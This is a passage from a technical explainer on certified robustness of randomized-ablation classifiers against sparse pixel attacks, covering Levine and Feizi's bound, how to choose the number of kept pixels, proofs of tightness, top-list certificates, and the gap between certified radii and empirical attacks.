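For the handwritten 7 in the previous section, with $k = 45$ and a vote share of at least 0.912, the approximation gives 9.3 pixels, while the exact count certifies 8. The approximation always overestimates the certified number of pixels because it slightly understates the overlap probability. It is useful for seeing how $k$ matters, but a real certificate needs the exact formula.

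The factor $d/k$ halves whenever $k$ doubles. The logarithm depends only on the vote share and is zero at a share of 50%, 0.11 at 60%, 0.36 at 80% and 0.69 at 100%. Keeping more elements therefore increases the radius only if the logarithm grows by a larger percentage than $k$ does.

The logarithm grows quickly when the vote is close. Raising the winning class's share from 55% to 60% doubles it, while raising the share from 90% to 95% adds only 17%. Once the vote is unanimous, the logarithm cannot grow, and each additional pixel kept shrinks the radius.

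Levine and Feizi's CIFAR-10 measurements from 2019 show both phases. Levine and Feizi report how often the base classifier labels an ablated test image correctly, which equals the correct label's average vote share over the test set. The table shows the radius the approximation would give an image with that vote share.

| Pixels kept $k$ (of 1,024) | Average vote share | $d/k$ | Logarithm | Approximate radius |
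|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 57.7% | 41.0 | 0.080 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 68.3% | 20.5 | 0.202 | 4.1 |
| 75 | 74.1% | 13.7 | 0.275 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 77.9% | 10.2 | 0.327 | 3.3 |
| 125 | 80.5% | 8.2 | 0.364 | 3.0 |
| 150 | 83.2% | 6.8 | 0.403 | 2.8 |

Keeping 50 pixels instead of 25 doubles $k$ but multiplies the logarithm by 2.5, so the radius rises. Keeping 150 instead of 75 also doubles $k$ but multiplies the logarithm by only 1.46, so the radius falls.

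### The largest possible radius

Even a perfect base classifier cannot do better than a unanimous vote. Setting $p_A = 1$ gives the *largest possible radius*,

$$\rho < \frac{d}{k}\ln 2 \approx 0.69\,\frac{d}{k}.$$

Dividing by $d$ shows that the certified share of the input is at most about $0.69/k$, whatever the input's size. A classifier that keeps 45 pixels can certify a prediction against changes to at most about 1.5% of the picture, and one that keeps 1,000 pixels is limited to about 0.07%.

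When $k$ is small, a better estimate of the limit is $1 - 2^{-1/k}$. In a large input, all $k$ kept elements avoid the changed ones with probability of about $(1 - \rho/d)^k$, which must exceed one half. The limit is therefore 12.9% of the input for $k = 5$ and just under half for $k = 1$. A classifier that recognised pictures from one random pixel could tolerate an attacker changing almost half of the pixels, but no such classifier exists for ordinary pictures.

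Whether higher resolution helps depends on how many pixels the base classifier needs. If 1,000 pixels are enough to recognise an object at any resolution, a picture with four times as many pixels allows a certified radius four times as large. But if the classifier needs a fixed percentage of the pixels, $d/k$ is constant and so is the maximum radius. A classifier that keeps 5% of the pixels can certify robustness to at most about 13 changed pixels at any resolution.

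The number 0.69 comes from the majority vote. For a detector that only has to keep its score above a threshold $\tau$, the same steps give a limit of $(d/k)\ln(1/\tau)$, which at a threshold of 0.1 is more than three times the majority-vote limit. These limits assume that the attacker changes elements without adding or deleting any.

### Measured radii on MNIST

Levine and Feizi trained a separate MNIST classifier for each of twenty values of $k$. The table lists some of their results next to the largest possible radius, computed with the exact formula for $\Delta(\rho)$.

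| Pixels kept $k$ (of 784) | Accuracy | Median certified radius | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.3% | none | 101 |
| 10 | 74.9% | 0 | 52 |
| 20 | 90.3% | 3 | 26 |
| 30 | 94.7% | 7 | 17 |
| 40 | 96.3% | 8 | 13 |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 | 11 |
| 60 | 97.8% | 7 | 8 |
| 80 | 98.4% | 5 | 6 |
| 95 | 98.7% | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 | 5 |

Accuracy keeps rising with $k$ after the radius has started to fall. As $k$ increases from 45 to 100 pixels, the classifier's accuracy rises by two percentage points and its median radius halves.

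At small $k$, the base classifier limits the certificate. With five pixels kept, the count would allow a radius of 101, but the smoothed classifier gets two thirds of the digits wrong, so there is no median radius. With ten kept, it classifies about three quarters of them correctly, but for most digits the winning label's share of the votes is too close to 50% to certify even one changed pixel.

The median radii imply that the vote share Levine and Feizi could establish for the median digit was between 0.57 and 0.60 with 20 pixels kept, between 0.74 and 0.77 with 30, and between 0.88 and 0.91 with 45. From 20 to 45 pixels, $k$ slightly more than doubled while the logarithm more than quadrupled. From 45 to 100, $k$ more than doubled again, but the logarithm could grow by at most 46% because it was already close to its ceiling.

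At the other end of the table, with 95 pixels kept, the median radius equals the largest possible radius, so a better network could not increase it.

### Measured radii on photographs

The CIFAR-10 classifiers also reach that point, but at much lower accuracy.

| Pixels kept $k$ (of 1,024) | Accuracy | Median certified radius | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 68.4% | 6 | 27 |
| 50 | 74.2% | 7 | 13 |
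| 75 | 78.3% | 7 | 9 |
| 100 | 80.9% | 6 | 6 |
| 125 | 83.3% | 5 | 5 |
| 150 | 85.2% | 4 | 4 |

From $k = 100$ upwards, the number of pixels kept determines the median certified radius. These medians are about twice the radii that the average vote shares suggested, because vote shares vary widely between images. With 100 pixels kept, the average share was 77.9%, but at least half of the test images exceeded the 96.1% threshold for certifying six pixels. So the base classifier's votes must be nearly unanimous on most images and very inaccurate on some of the others.

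The same type of network without ablation scored 93.0% on CIFAR-10, so even the classifier that keeps 150 pixels, with a radius of four, is almost eight points less accurate. The corresponding loss on MNIST is tiny. Levine and Feizi attribute the larger loss on CIFAR-10 to its images being complex but low-resolution, so that each pixel carries a lot of the information about the label.

For ImageNet they tested three values of $k$ on 400 randomly chosen pictures.

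| Pixels kept $k$ (of 50,176) | Accuracy | Median radius, all pictures | Median radius, correctly classified pictures | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52.8% | 0 | 63 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 61.0% | 16 | 33 | 34 |
| 2,000 | 62.5% | 11 | 16 | 17 |

The best $k$ depends on which median is used. Over all pictures, the median radius is largest at $k = 1,000$. Among correctly classified pictures, it is clearly largest at $k = 500$ and roughly halves each time $k$ doubles, as the limit does. The median over all pictures is zero at $k = 500$ mostly because accuracy is low. Only about 211 of the 400 pictures got the right label, so this median depends on the dozen or so correctly classified pictures with the weakest certificates.

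For pictures the classifier gets right, then, the number of pixels kept, $k$, limits the radius. At $k = 1{,}000$, unanimous votes on every such picture would raise their median radius only from 33 to 34. A better network could still help by getting more pictures right or by doing equally well with fewer pixels, since halving $k$ without losing votes would double the radius.

### A different condition favours a smaller $k$

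All these figures use the majority condition. In 2023, Hammoudeh and Lowd reran randomized ablation over a wider range of $k$. They certified the same kind of classifier with both Levine and Feizi's majority condition and the method of Jia and colleagues, which compares the winning class with the runner-up.

On CIFAR-10, the majority condition again gave a best median of 7 pixels, for $k$ between 30 and 75. The runner-up comparison gave a best median of 10, for $k$ between 10 and 15. On MNIST, the best median rose from 8 to 10, and the best $k$ fell to 25.

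The gap between the two conditions is largest when the fewest pixels are kept. With ten CIFAR-10 pixels kept, the median was 0 under the majority condition and 10 under the runner-up condition. With so few pixels, the base classifier spreads its wrong votes over many labels, and the runner-up comparison helps in that case. At this $k$, ten changed pixels affect only 9.4% of the copies. A lead of 19 percentage points, such as 45% of the votes against 26%, is therefore enough to certify robustness to those changes, whereas the majority condition requires a share above 59.4%.

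The comparison lets a classifier with a small $k$ get closer to its largest possible radius, which was already high. It does not raise that maximum, because a unanimous vote is the best case under either condition. Reducing the number of kept pixels from 75 to 15 raised the median certified radius from 7 to 10 but lowered accuracy from 78.1% to 64.7%.

### Choosing $k$ for an expected attack

Suppose we know roughly how many elements an attacker can change. Turning the limit around gives a ceiling on $k$,

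$$k < 0.69\,\frac{d}{\rho},$$

and above it the certified accuracy is exactly zero, however good the network is. Levine and Feizi's later paper, *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, contains a clean example at 25 changed pixels. On CIFAR-10, keeping 25 pixels gave a certified accuracy of 13.3% and keeping 50 gave zero. The largest possible radii for those two settings are 27 and 13.

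Setting $k$ at the ceiling is also a mistake, because then only a unanimous vote gives a certificate. At half the ceiling, the correct label needs about 79% of the votes, and at a quarter, about 66%. The table shows which of ten values of $k$ did best in Hammoudeh and Lowd's MNIST experiments with the runner-up comparison. The ceilings are exact.

| Changed pixels $\rho$ | Largest $k$ that can certify any digit | Best $k$ tested | Certified accuracy at $\rho$ | Accuracy without attack |
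|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 124 | 60 | 88.5% | 97.8% |
| 8 | 64 | 40 | 62.4% | 96.1% |
| 12 | 43 | 20 | 39.4% | 90.1% |
| 16 | 32 | 20 | 24.4% | 90.1% |
| 20 | 26 | 10 | 17.9% | 74.7% |

The best $k$ is around half the ceiling each time. On CIFAR-10 it was lower, between a fifth and a third of the ceiling for attacks of 13, 26 and 39 pixels. With the majority condition it was again a little under half. Half the ceiling therefore seems a reasonable starting value, or less if the certificate uses the runner-up's votes and there are many labels. The final choice should come from testing several values on held-out data.

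When the best $k$ is uncertain, keeping too few elements is safer than keeping too many. Against eight changed MNIST pixels, $k = 20$ still certified 58.3% of the digits, four points below the best setting, while $k = 60$ certified 39.8% and $k = 85$ certified none. A low $k$ does reduce accuracy on unaltered images, which matters more if attacks are rare.

For large attacks, there may be no value of $k$ worth using. Hammoudeh and Lowd include a classifier that labels every MNIST digit "1". It is right 11.35% of the time, and no attack can change its answer. Against 24 changed pixels, the best ablation classifier in their tests reached 13.5%, only about two percentage points higher.

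Inputs with few elements reach the limit sooner. Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested a weather dataset with 128 features per input, such as date and latitude, counting a prediction as correct if it was within 3°C of the true temperature. Keeping 45 features gave an accuracy of 75.2% and a median radius of 1, the largest possible for that setting. The classifier could certify four changed features only if it kept at most 20.

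Each row of the MNIST table above describes a different classifier. The one with $k = 60$ has a certified accuracy of 88.5% against four changes and 0% against twelve. Certifying each picture at several values of $k$ and reporting the largest radius would not give a valid guarantee, because the results would not all belong to a single classifier. If the deployed system picked $k$ separately for each input, an attacker might be able to alter the picture so that the system picked a different $k$.

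Gaussian smoothing has the same problem with its noise level. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) addresses it by proving that the noise level may vary between inputs, provided that it stays constant within the certified region around each one. The resulting system does well at both small and large radii, which no single noise level achieved. The same approach should work for ablation. A separate smoothed classifier could choose $k$, with its own certificate that $\rho$ changes to the input would not alter the choice. The system's radius would be the smaller of the two radii, so it could never exceed the selector's largest possible radius, and the selector would have to be very robust for this to be worthwhile.

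### Base models that need fewer pixels

Because the limit is so strict, the most valuable improvement would be a base classifier that can recognise images from less of each image. Levine and Feizi used standard image networks of their day, and several newer lines of work study how to recognise images from incomplete data.

One of them selects the most informative pixels instead of random ones. Kang and Seo (2026), in *Prior-aware and Context-guided Group Sampling for Active Probabilistic Subsampling*, train a network that starts with a learned pattern of pixels and then picks more based on the pixels already sampled. With 3% of each MNIST image, about 24 pixels, it classified 93.9% of test digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 54.3% with 2% of the pixels, 70.8% with 8% and 82.7% with 20%.

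These selections cannot simply replace random ones in a certificate. The later choices depend on the values of the earlier pixels, so the counting proof does not apply. The learned starting pattern is also the same for every image, so its pixels would appear in every copy and an attacker could target them.

Choosing the pixels may also matter less than it seems. Levine and Feizi's base classifier labelled 74.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly from a random 7.3% of their pixels, which is better than Kang and Seo's result with 8% carefully chosen ones. Kang and Seo used a different network with only four convolutional layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing pixels, but it suggests that the strength of the network matters at least as much.

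*Masked autoencoders* look like more natural candidates because they are trained on incomplete pictures, learning from unlabelled images by filling in hidden parts. They usually divide a picture into square patches, often 196, and hide whole patches. *Growing to See* (2026) compares several ways of pretraining such networks and then removes random patches at test time. With half of the patches gone, one network kept about 75% of its normal ImageNet accuracy and another about 52%, although their accuracies on complete pictures differed by less than one percentage point. *CODI* (2026), a different method of learning from unlabelled images, also reports better recognition when random patches are missing.

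So pretraining can make a large difference to how well a network copes with missing patches, and a test on complete pictures would not reveal it. But hiding half of the patches is far too little for a certificate, because a single changed patch would then appear in half of the copies, and even a unanimous vote would not be enough. Keeping 20 of 196 patches allows a radius of at most 6 patches, and keeping 4 allows at most 30. Whether these networks make better base classifiers depends on their accuracy with so few patches.

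Keeping random patches instead of random pixels does not weaken the guarantee against scattered pixel changes, since six changed pixels can touch at most six patches. For the same share of the picture kept, the guarantee covers about as many changed patches as it would changed pixels, even if every pixel in those patches changes. However, the network loses the even coverage of the picture that scattered pixels give it.

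The limit of $0.69/k$ comes from voting over random subsets, so it need not apply to other kinds of classifier. In *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024) propose Box-NN, which uses the whole image and takes no vote. It represents each class by a set of boxes, each specifying a range of allowed values for every pixel, and assigns an image to the class of the nearest box. If distance means the number of pixels outside their allowed ranges, changing one pixel alters it by at most one, so an image that is clearly nearer to one class's boxes than to any other's gets a certificate directly. Pal and colleagues report better certificates than randomized ablation on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of small clothing pictures. Both datasets consist of centred objects on plain backgrounds, where fixed ranges for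 each pixel make sense. In ordinary photographs the same object can appear anywhere and in any light, so such boxes would probably fit much less well.

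## In what sense is the bound the best possible?

A stronger base classifier can give larger radii. Jia and colleagues showed that no proof that relies only on the vote shares can certify a larger radius than the counting argument does, even though that argument pessimistically assumes that every affected copy voted for the winning label before the attack and votes for the runner-up afterwards.

Such a proof gives a *black-box* certificate, which assumes nothing about the base classifier beyond its vote shares. The certificate is *tight* if, for every attack larger than the certified radius, some base classifier has the same vote shares and fails. A larger radius would be wrong for that classifier, so no proof that uses only the vote shares can certify one. Cohen and colleagues had already proved tightness for Gaussian noise.

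Levine and Feizi use "tight" in a looser sense, to mean that their certificate's median of 8 pixels on MNIST is close to the 9 or so that attacks must change to fool an unprotected network. That comparison involves two different classifiers, and it doesn't show whether a better proof exists.

### A base classifier that reaches the bound

The example with six elements, two of them kept, is small enough to build a worst-case classifier by hand. Suppose the elements are pixels and all six are black. The base classifier follows two rules:

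- If either visible pixel is not black, answer B.
- If both are black, answer B for the pairs 12 and 34, and A for the other 13 pairs.

On the original picture, A wins 13 to 2, as it did when we first counted these copies, so the certified radius is 1.

Now an attacker paints pixels 5 and 6 white. All nine copies that show either pixel switch from A to B, so A loses 4 to 11, which is the worst case in the counting argument. Painting any other two pixels white would also change the prediction, because only six copies would remain entirely black and A needs eight votes to win. The certificate is therefore exactly right for this classifier, since the prediction survives any change to one pixel but no change to two.

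This classifier could have produced the score of 13 to 2, so no valid proof based only on that score can guarantee that the prediction stays the same after two changes to the input.

A single vote can decide whether a certificate exists. If the score had been 12 to 3, one change could make A lose 7 to 8 in a similar classifier. If the three votes against A had been two for B and one for C, the worst case would be a 7–7 tie between A and B. The margin condition requires a strict lead, so it gives no certificate here, although A might still win under a favourable tie-breaking rule. Jia and colleagues count a tie as a failure in their theorem.

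### The worst case in general

To find the worst base classifier for any $d$, $k$ and $\rho$, we fix an original input and a changed one that differs from it in $\rho$ elements. Each has $N = \binom{d}{k}$ ablated copies. We sort these copies into three groups by which of the two inputs can produce them.

| Copies that can come from | Number of copies | In the example with $\rho = 2$ | Chance of each, original input | Chance of each, changed input |
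|---|---|---|---|---|
| the original only | $N\Delta(\rho)$ | 9 | $1/N$ | 0 |
| both inputs | $N(1-\Delta(\rho))$ | 6 | $1/N$ | $1/N$ |
| the changed input only | $N\Delta(\rho)$ | 9 | 0 | $1/N$ |

The base classifier must answer A with probability $p_A$ on copies of the original input. We want to know how rarely it could answer A on copies of the changed input.

The *Neyman–Pearson lemma*, a 1933 result about statistical tests, solves this kind of problem. Here the outcomes are random copies, and each of the two inputs gives a probability distribution over them. For a fixed probability of A under the first distribution, the probability of A under the second is smallest when the classifier assigns A to outcomes in decreasing order of the ratio of their first probability to their second. If it withheld A from some high-ratio outcomes, it would have to make up the lost probability with low-ratio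 ones, which add more under the second distribution.

The worst classifier therefore outputs A on every copy that only the original can produce. These copies make up a share $\Delta(\rho)$ of the original's copies, and none of them can occur after the attack. The remaining $p_A - \Delta(\rho)$ of A's votes must come from copies that both inputs can produce, so the attack doesn't remove them. The classifier never outputs A on copies that only the changed input can produce, so A's share after the attack is exactly $p_A - \Delta(\rho)$, or zero if $p_A$ is smaller than $\Delta(\rho)$.

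Similarly, B gains the most when all of its original votes are on copies that both inputs can produce, so that B keeps them, and every copy that only the changed input can produce is also a vote for B. B's share then rises to $p_B + \Delta(\rho)$.

Levine and Feizi's proof gives the same two limits more simply, but it doesn't show that any classifier reaches them. It also treats each label separately, though A's largest loss and B's largest gain can happen together. For this to happen, the votes from copies common to both inputs must include $p_A - \Delta(\rho)$ for A and $p_B$ for B. These copies make up $1 - \Delta(\rho)$ of the total, which is enough because $p_A + p_B$ is never more than 1. The margin condition, $p_A - p_B > 2\Delta(\rho)$, therefore cannot be relaxed.

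The majority condition ignores the runner-up's share. Lee and colleagues note that a threshold of one half gives a tight radius when there are two labels, but only a sufficient condition when there are more. The condition is still the best possible if we know only $p_A$, because a single rival label might hold all the other votes.

For the handwritten 7 from the earlier sections, the lower bound on the vote share was 0.912 and the certificate covered changes to at most eight pixels. A base classifier with that vote share can fail when nine pixels change. Suppose it answers "7" on every copy that shows any of nine particular pixels, which is 41.4% of the copies, and answers "1" on all of those copies once an attacker has changed the nine pixels. The vote share for "7" then falls from 91.2% to 49.8%, and "7" loses.

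### The same problem as a knapsack

Chen and colleagues describe the search for the worst classifier as a *knapsack problem*, in which one fills a bag with items that each have a weight and a value. Each ablated copy is an item whose weight is its probability under the original input and whose value is its probability under the changed input. Putting a copy in the bag means labelling it A. The total weight must equal $p_A$, and the worst classifier is the selection with the lowest total value.

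If the bag may hold fractions of items, the solution is to pack them in order of value per unit of weight, starting with the lowest. Any other selection includes some of an item with a higher ratio while leaving out some of an item with a lower one, so replacing a little of the first with an equal weight of the second lowers the total value.

With ablation, every item that has any weight has a ratio of either 0 or 1. Copies that only the original can produce are worth nothing, and together they weigh $\Delta(\rho)$. Copies that both inputs can produce are worth as much as they weigh. Copies that only the changed input can produce weigh nothing, so they do not help to fill the bag and stay out of it. The bag is therefore worth nothing until its weight reaches $\Delta(\rho)$, and from then on its value rises one for one with the weight:

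$$\text{lowest possible share of A after the attack} = \max\{0,\; p_A - \Delta(\rho)\}.$$

Chen and colleagues derive this for tokens that are hidden independently, but a fixed $k$ gives the same two ratios and the same result.

With Gaussian noise, the ratio of a noisy picture's probability under the attacked input to its probability under the original varies continuously. The pictures with the lowest ratios lie on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. The worst-case classifier assigns the winning class to these pictures until they account for that class's share of the original vote, which gives Cohen and colleagues' radius. Every noisy picture could have come from either input and so counts in both votes, which is why the certified radius can grow without limit as the vote approaches unanimity.

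With ablation, some copies of the changed input could never have come from the original, so the votes on the original give no information about how the base classifier labels them. Even if the vote is unanimous, the guarantee ends once these copies make up half of the vote on the changed input, which sets the largest possible radius. Lee and colleagues found that noise drawn uniformly from a fixed interval also has a maximum radius, whatever the vote share, because it too has outcomes that only one of the inputs can produce.

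### The theorem and its conditions

In practice we have a lower bound $\underline{p_A}$ and upper bounds $\overline{p_i}$ from a sample instead of the exact shares. Jia and colleagues first sharpen these bounds. If the base classifier always gives the same copy the same label, every true vote share is a whole number of copies divided by $N$. The lower bound can therefore go up to the next multiple of $1/N$, and the upper bounds can go down to the previous one:

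$$\underline{p_A}' = \frac{\lceil N\,\underline{p_A} \rceil}{N}, \qquad \overline{p_i}' = \frac{\lfloor N\,\overline{p_i} \rfloor}{N}.$$

This can matter when there are only 15 copies. Suppose a sample shows that A's share is at least 0.81 and the runner-up's is at most 0.19. The difference of 0.62 is below the 0.667 needed to certify one change. But votes are whole numbers, so A must have at least 13 of the 15 and the runner-up at most 2. A's lead is therefore at least 11/15, or about 0.733, which is enough to certify the change.

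For photographs the rounding has no visible effect. Keeping 50 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture gives about $3 \times 10^{85}$ possible ablated copies, so rounding moves each bound by less than $10^{-85}$. The error from sampling 100,000 copies is on the order of a thousandth. Jia and colleagues found that their radius differed negligibly from Levine and Feizi's on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and they used their own formula for both methods in their comparison.

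Rounding is still useful in the proof because a worst-case classifier needs a set of copies with exactly the right total share. A copy can't be split, so such a set exists only when that share is a multiple of $1/N$.

The theorem for a single label then says the following. Let $r$ be the largest $\rho$ for which the rounded bounds satisfy the margin condition. For any attack that changes more than $r$ elements, some base classifier is consistent with the bounds, and with it A either loses or ties. The theorem makes no assumptions about the base classifier, but it does place three conditions on the numbers:

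- The bounds for A and the runner-up add up to at most 1, which leaves room for both sets of votes among the copies common to the two inputs.
- The lower bound for A and the upper bounds for all the other labels add up to at least 1, so that every copy can have a label without any label exceeding its bound.
- $\binom{d-r-2}{k-1} \ge 1$, which means that each copy hides at least $r + 1$ elements. The proof uses this only for lists of several labels, and it holds easily when a copy hides most of the input.

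### Certifying a list of labels

Many image-recognition services return a short list of likely labels instead of a single label. For these services, the useful guarantee is that the correct label stays on the list. Papers call this a *top-k* certificate, but here $m$ is the number of labels returned, because $k$ already denotes the number of elements kept.

To push label A off a list of $m$ labels, an attacker must make $m$ other labels tie with A or beat it. The attacker controls only a share $\Delta(\rho)$ of the votes and must divide it among those labels.

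Suppose 10 of the 15 copies vote for A, three for B, one for C and one for D, and the list has two labels. An attacker who changes one element can take five votes from A, leaving it with five. Giving all five to B would put B first with eight votes, so A's first place is not safe. But A would drop off the list only if B and C each had at least five votes. B needs two more and C needs four more, for a total of six, and the attacker has only five to give.

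For the general condition, take the $m$ strongest rivals of A and let $s_t$ be the combined vote share of the $t$ weakest among them. After the attack those $t$ labels share at most $s_t + \Delta(\rho)$ of the votes, so at least one of them has no more than the average, $(s_t + \Delta(\rho))/t$. If A is sure to stay above this average for some $t$, then at least one of the $m$ rivals remains behind it. Jia and colleagues' condition is therefore

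$$p_A - \Delta(\rho) > \min_{1 \le t \le m} \frac{s_t + \Delta(\rho)}{t}.$$

With $m = 1$ this is the margin condition. The condition applies to any label, so we can certify that the correct label stays on the list even if it initially ranks second or third.

A longer list also raises the largest possible radius. If the original vote is unanimous, the condition becomes $\Delta(\rho) < m/(m+1)$, and the approximation from the previous section gives

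$$\rho < \frac{d}{k}\ln(m+1).$$

For three labels, the logarithm is 1.39 instead of 0.69, so the exact limit rises from 34 changed pixels to 68 when the classifier keeps 1,000 of an ImageNet picture's 50,176 pixels.

For lists, Jia and colleagues prove that the radius is *almost tight*, meaning that no black-box proof can extend it by more than one element. They say the gap arises because copies cannot be split, which makes it hard to give each of several rivals exactly the share the worst case requires. Gaussian noise doesn't have this problem because it is continuous.

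The extra element may only be a feature of their proof. Suppose C had two votes in the example above and D had none. The condition would then fail, and five votes would be just enough to bring B and C level with A at five each. In general, if the condition fails, all $m$ rivals can be brought at least level with A without splitting any votes. So if a tie counts as a failure, as it does for a single label, the list certificate appears to be tight as well.

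Jia and colleagues tested lists of three labels on 500 images from each dataset. The table shows the share of images for which they could certify the correct label against five changed pixels.

| Dataset | Pixels kept | Correct label stays first | Correct label stays in the top three | Top three, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 60.8% | 69.2% | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 of 1,024 | 63.6% | 78.0% | 0.4% |

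A tight bound is the best possible only for a given way of randomizing the input and a given set of attacks. The certificate behind the last column is also tight, but for attacks limited by the straight-line distance between two pictures instead of the number of changed pixels. Fully repainting five pixels can move a picture by up to $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, when colour values run from 0 to 1. To cover that attack, the certificate must cover every change up to that size, including small changes to all the pixels at once.

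The gain from a longer list was larger for three-dimensional shapes. On ModelNet40, a standard collection, Jia and colleagues kept 16 points per copy and allowed 50 modified points. They certified the correct label in first place for 57.0% of shapes and in the top three for 77.5%.

### Equal votes, unequal robustness

The bound is tight over all base classifiers with the same vote shares, but the one in use may be much more robust than the worst of them. Scholten and colleagues describe the certificate as a calculation for the least robust classifier with the observed probability. Two networks with the same vote shares therefore get the same radius, even if they would behave very differently under attack. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* writes the certificate as a function of the vote share alone.

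For example, suppose A wins 12 to 3 among the 15 copies. The black-box radius is 0 because the three votes for B might come from copies 12, 13 and 23. In that case, an attacker who changed element 5 could turn five votes for A into votes for B, and A would lose 7 to 8.

But suppose the votes for B come from copies 12, 34 and 56. Every element appears in exactly one of these copies. Whichever element the attacker changes, one of the five affected copies already voted for B, so A loses at most four votes and at worst wins 8 to 7. This prediction is provably safe against any single change, even though its vote shares are the same as before. Proving this requires knowing which copies voted for B as well as how many did.

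This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only proofs based on vote shares. Chen and colleagues likewise note that improving their own bound requires information beyond $p_A$, and that such information may allow stronger certificates. Lee and colleagues, for example, obtain stronger guarantees for decision trees by using knowledge of how a tree makes its predictions.

For a large neural network, such information is harder to get. There are more than $10^{18}$ ways to choose eight pixels of an MNIST digit, too many to check the votes affected by each choice. But a trained network is unlikely to resemble the worst-case classifier, which correctly labels every copy that shows at least one attacked pixel, then gives all those copies the same wrong label after the attack. So real attacks on ablation classifiers need many more changes than the certificate guarantees.

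## Why do attacks need more changes than the certificate guarantees?

In 2019, Levine and Feizi attacked their best MNIST classifier, which keeps 45 of the 784 pixels in each copy. Its median certified radius was 8 pixels. On a sample of 275 test digits, the attack had to change a median of 31 pixels to succeed. A wider vote margin could not have closed this gap, because even a unanimous vote certifies at most 11 pixels when each copy keeps 45.

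With 31 changed pixels, 84.6% of the copies include at least one of them. The counting argument assumes that all of those votes are lost, and the remaining 15.4% would be too few to keep the correct label ahead of a strong rival. If one rival label gets all the other votes, the correct label needs about half of the total to stay ahead until the 31st change, so the classifier must still label about 40% of the affected copies correctly.

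The proof of the bound shows where the pessimism enters. If $D$ is the set of changed positions and $T$ the random set of visible ones, then label A's vote share after the attack is exactly

$$p_A(x') = p_A(x) - \Pr(\text{A on } x \text{ and } T \text{ hits } D) + \Pr(\text{A on } x' \text{ and } T \text{ hits } D).$$

The middle term is the share of votes that A received from the affected copies before the attack. The proof replaces it with $\Delta(\rho)$, as if all of those copies had voted for A. The last term is the share A receives from them after the attack, which the proof replaces with zero. Each replacement can make the certificate smaller than the true robustness. The attack may also have used more pixels than necessary, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

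### How strong was the attack?

Levine and Feizi used the Pointwise attack, which adds random black and white pixels to a digit until the label changes, then restores original pixels one by one for as long as the label stays wrong. They ran it from ten random starts per digit and kept the best result. They also counted an abstention as a success, so their altered digits lie on the boundary between two labels. Each step of the attack required 10,000 runs of the base classifier, which is why they tested only 275 digits.

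The same attack had to change a median of 9 pixels against an ordinary network and 22 against the best earlier defence in the comparison. Levine and Feizi took the median of 9 as a sign that the attack is reasonably strong, since Carlini and Wagner's sparse attack changes 8.5 pixels on average. But the 9 and the 8.5 are both for undefended networks, and a vote over random copies is harder to attack. The Pointwise attack uses only whether the label is still wrong, so it has no information about which pixels move the vote most.

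A gradient-based attack could in principle find better pixels to change. Levine and Feizi did not try one, because each copy counts as one whole vote and whole votes have no useful gradient. A workaround existed for classifiers smoothed with Gaussian noise, but they judged that adapting it would change the standard sparse attack too much for a fair comparison with other defences.

More recent work on language models gives a reason to distrust attack results against randomized defences. Chen and colleagues let an automated search add 20 tokens to harmful requests. Nearly all the requests got past the deterministic defences they tested, but a defence that masks random tokens still appeared to stop 80% to 88% of them. They doubt that figure because 20 well-chosen tokens can change the apparent meaning of a request. They think the randomness mostly hinders the search, which misses many attacks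 that would succeed.

For a typical digit, the smallest successful attack therefore changes somewhere between 9 and 31 pixels, and this experiment cannot narrow the range further.

### Where the dissenting votes lie

The first replacement in the proof doesn't account for affected copies that already voted for a label other than A. The attacker gains less by controlling those copies.

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, tried to use this fact. Their method, RanMASK, hides random words of a text and takes a vote. They define $\beta$, the *conditional vote share*, as A's share of the votes on the original input among only those copies that show at least one element of $D$. The middle term of the equation above is then $\beta\Delta(\rho)$ when the attacker changes exactly $\rho$ elements, which gives

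$$p_A(x') \ge p_A(x) - \beta\,\Delta(\rho).$$

This inequality is correct and never weaker than the counting bound, which sets $\beta$ to 1. The difficulty is that $\beta$ depends on which elements the attacker changes.

In the 15-copy example where A wins 12 to 3, if the dissenting copies are 12, 34 and 56, $\beta$ is 0.8 for every element. If they are 12, 13 and 23 instead, $\beta$ is 0.6 for elements 1, 2 and 3 but 1 for elements 4, 5 and 6, so the attacker will choose one of the last three.

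In both cases, the average of $\beta$ over the six elements equals A's overall vote share, 0.8. The two are equal for any base classifier and any $\rho$, which we can prove by counting.

Let $N$ be the number of possible copies. Every set $D$ of $\rho$ elements affects exactly $N\Delta(\rho)$ of them, so $\beta$ for that set is the number of affected copies that vote for A, divided by $N\Delta(\rho)$. Now take any one copy that votes for A and draw $D$ at random. The probability that $D$ contains one of its $k$ visible elements is

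$$1 - \frac{\binom{d-k}{\rho}}{\binom{d}{\rho}} = 1 - \frac{\binom{d-\rho}{k}}{\binom{d}{k}} = \Delta(\rho).$$

The two fractions are equal because the chance that two sets overlap doesn't depend on which one is fixed and which is drawn at random. Since $Np_A$ copies vote for A, a random $D$ affects $Np_A\Delta(\rho)$ of them on average. Dividing by $N\Delta(\rho)$ gives an average $\beta$ of exactly $p_A$.

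The attacker's best choice cannot have a $\beta$ below the average, so the worst-case $\beta$ is at least $p_A$. The most that the refined bound could ever guarantee is therefore

$$p_A - p_A\Delta(\rho) = p_A\,(1 - \Delta(\rho)),$$

which improves on the counting bound by $(1 - p_A)\Delta(\rho)$. For a unanimous vote the improvement is zero, so the largest possible radius stays the same.

For the handwritten 7 from the earlier sections, with a vote share of at least 0.912, the improvement could raise the certified radius from 8 pixels to 10 at most, so the position of the dissenting votes explains little of the gap between 8 and 31. Reaching 10 would require the dissenting votes to be spread almost perfectly evenly over all choices of ten pixels, and we would have to prove that they were. We could estimate $\beta$ for each of the 784 choices of one changed pixel from a single sample of votes,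 but there are far too many choices of eight or more pixels to check.

### Why RanMASK's estimate is not a guarantee

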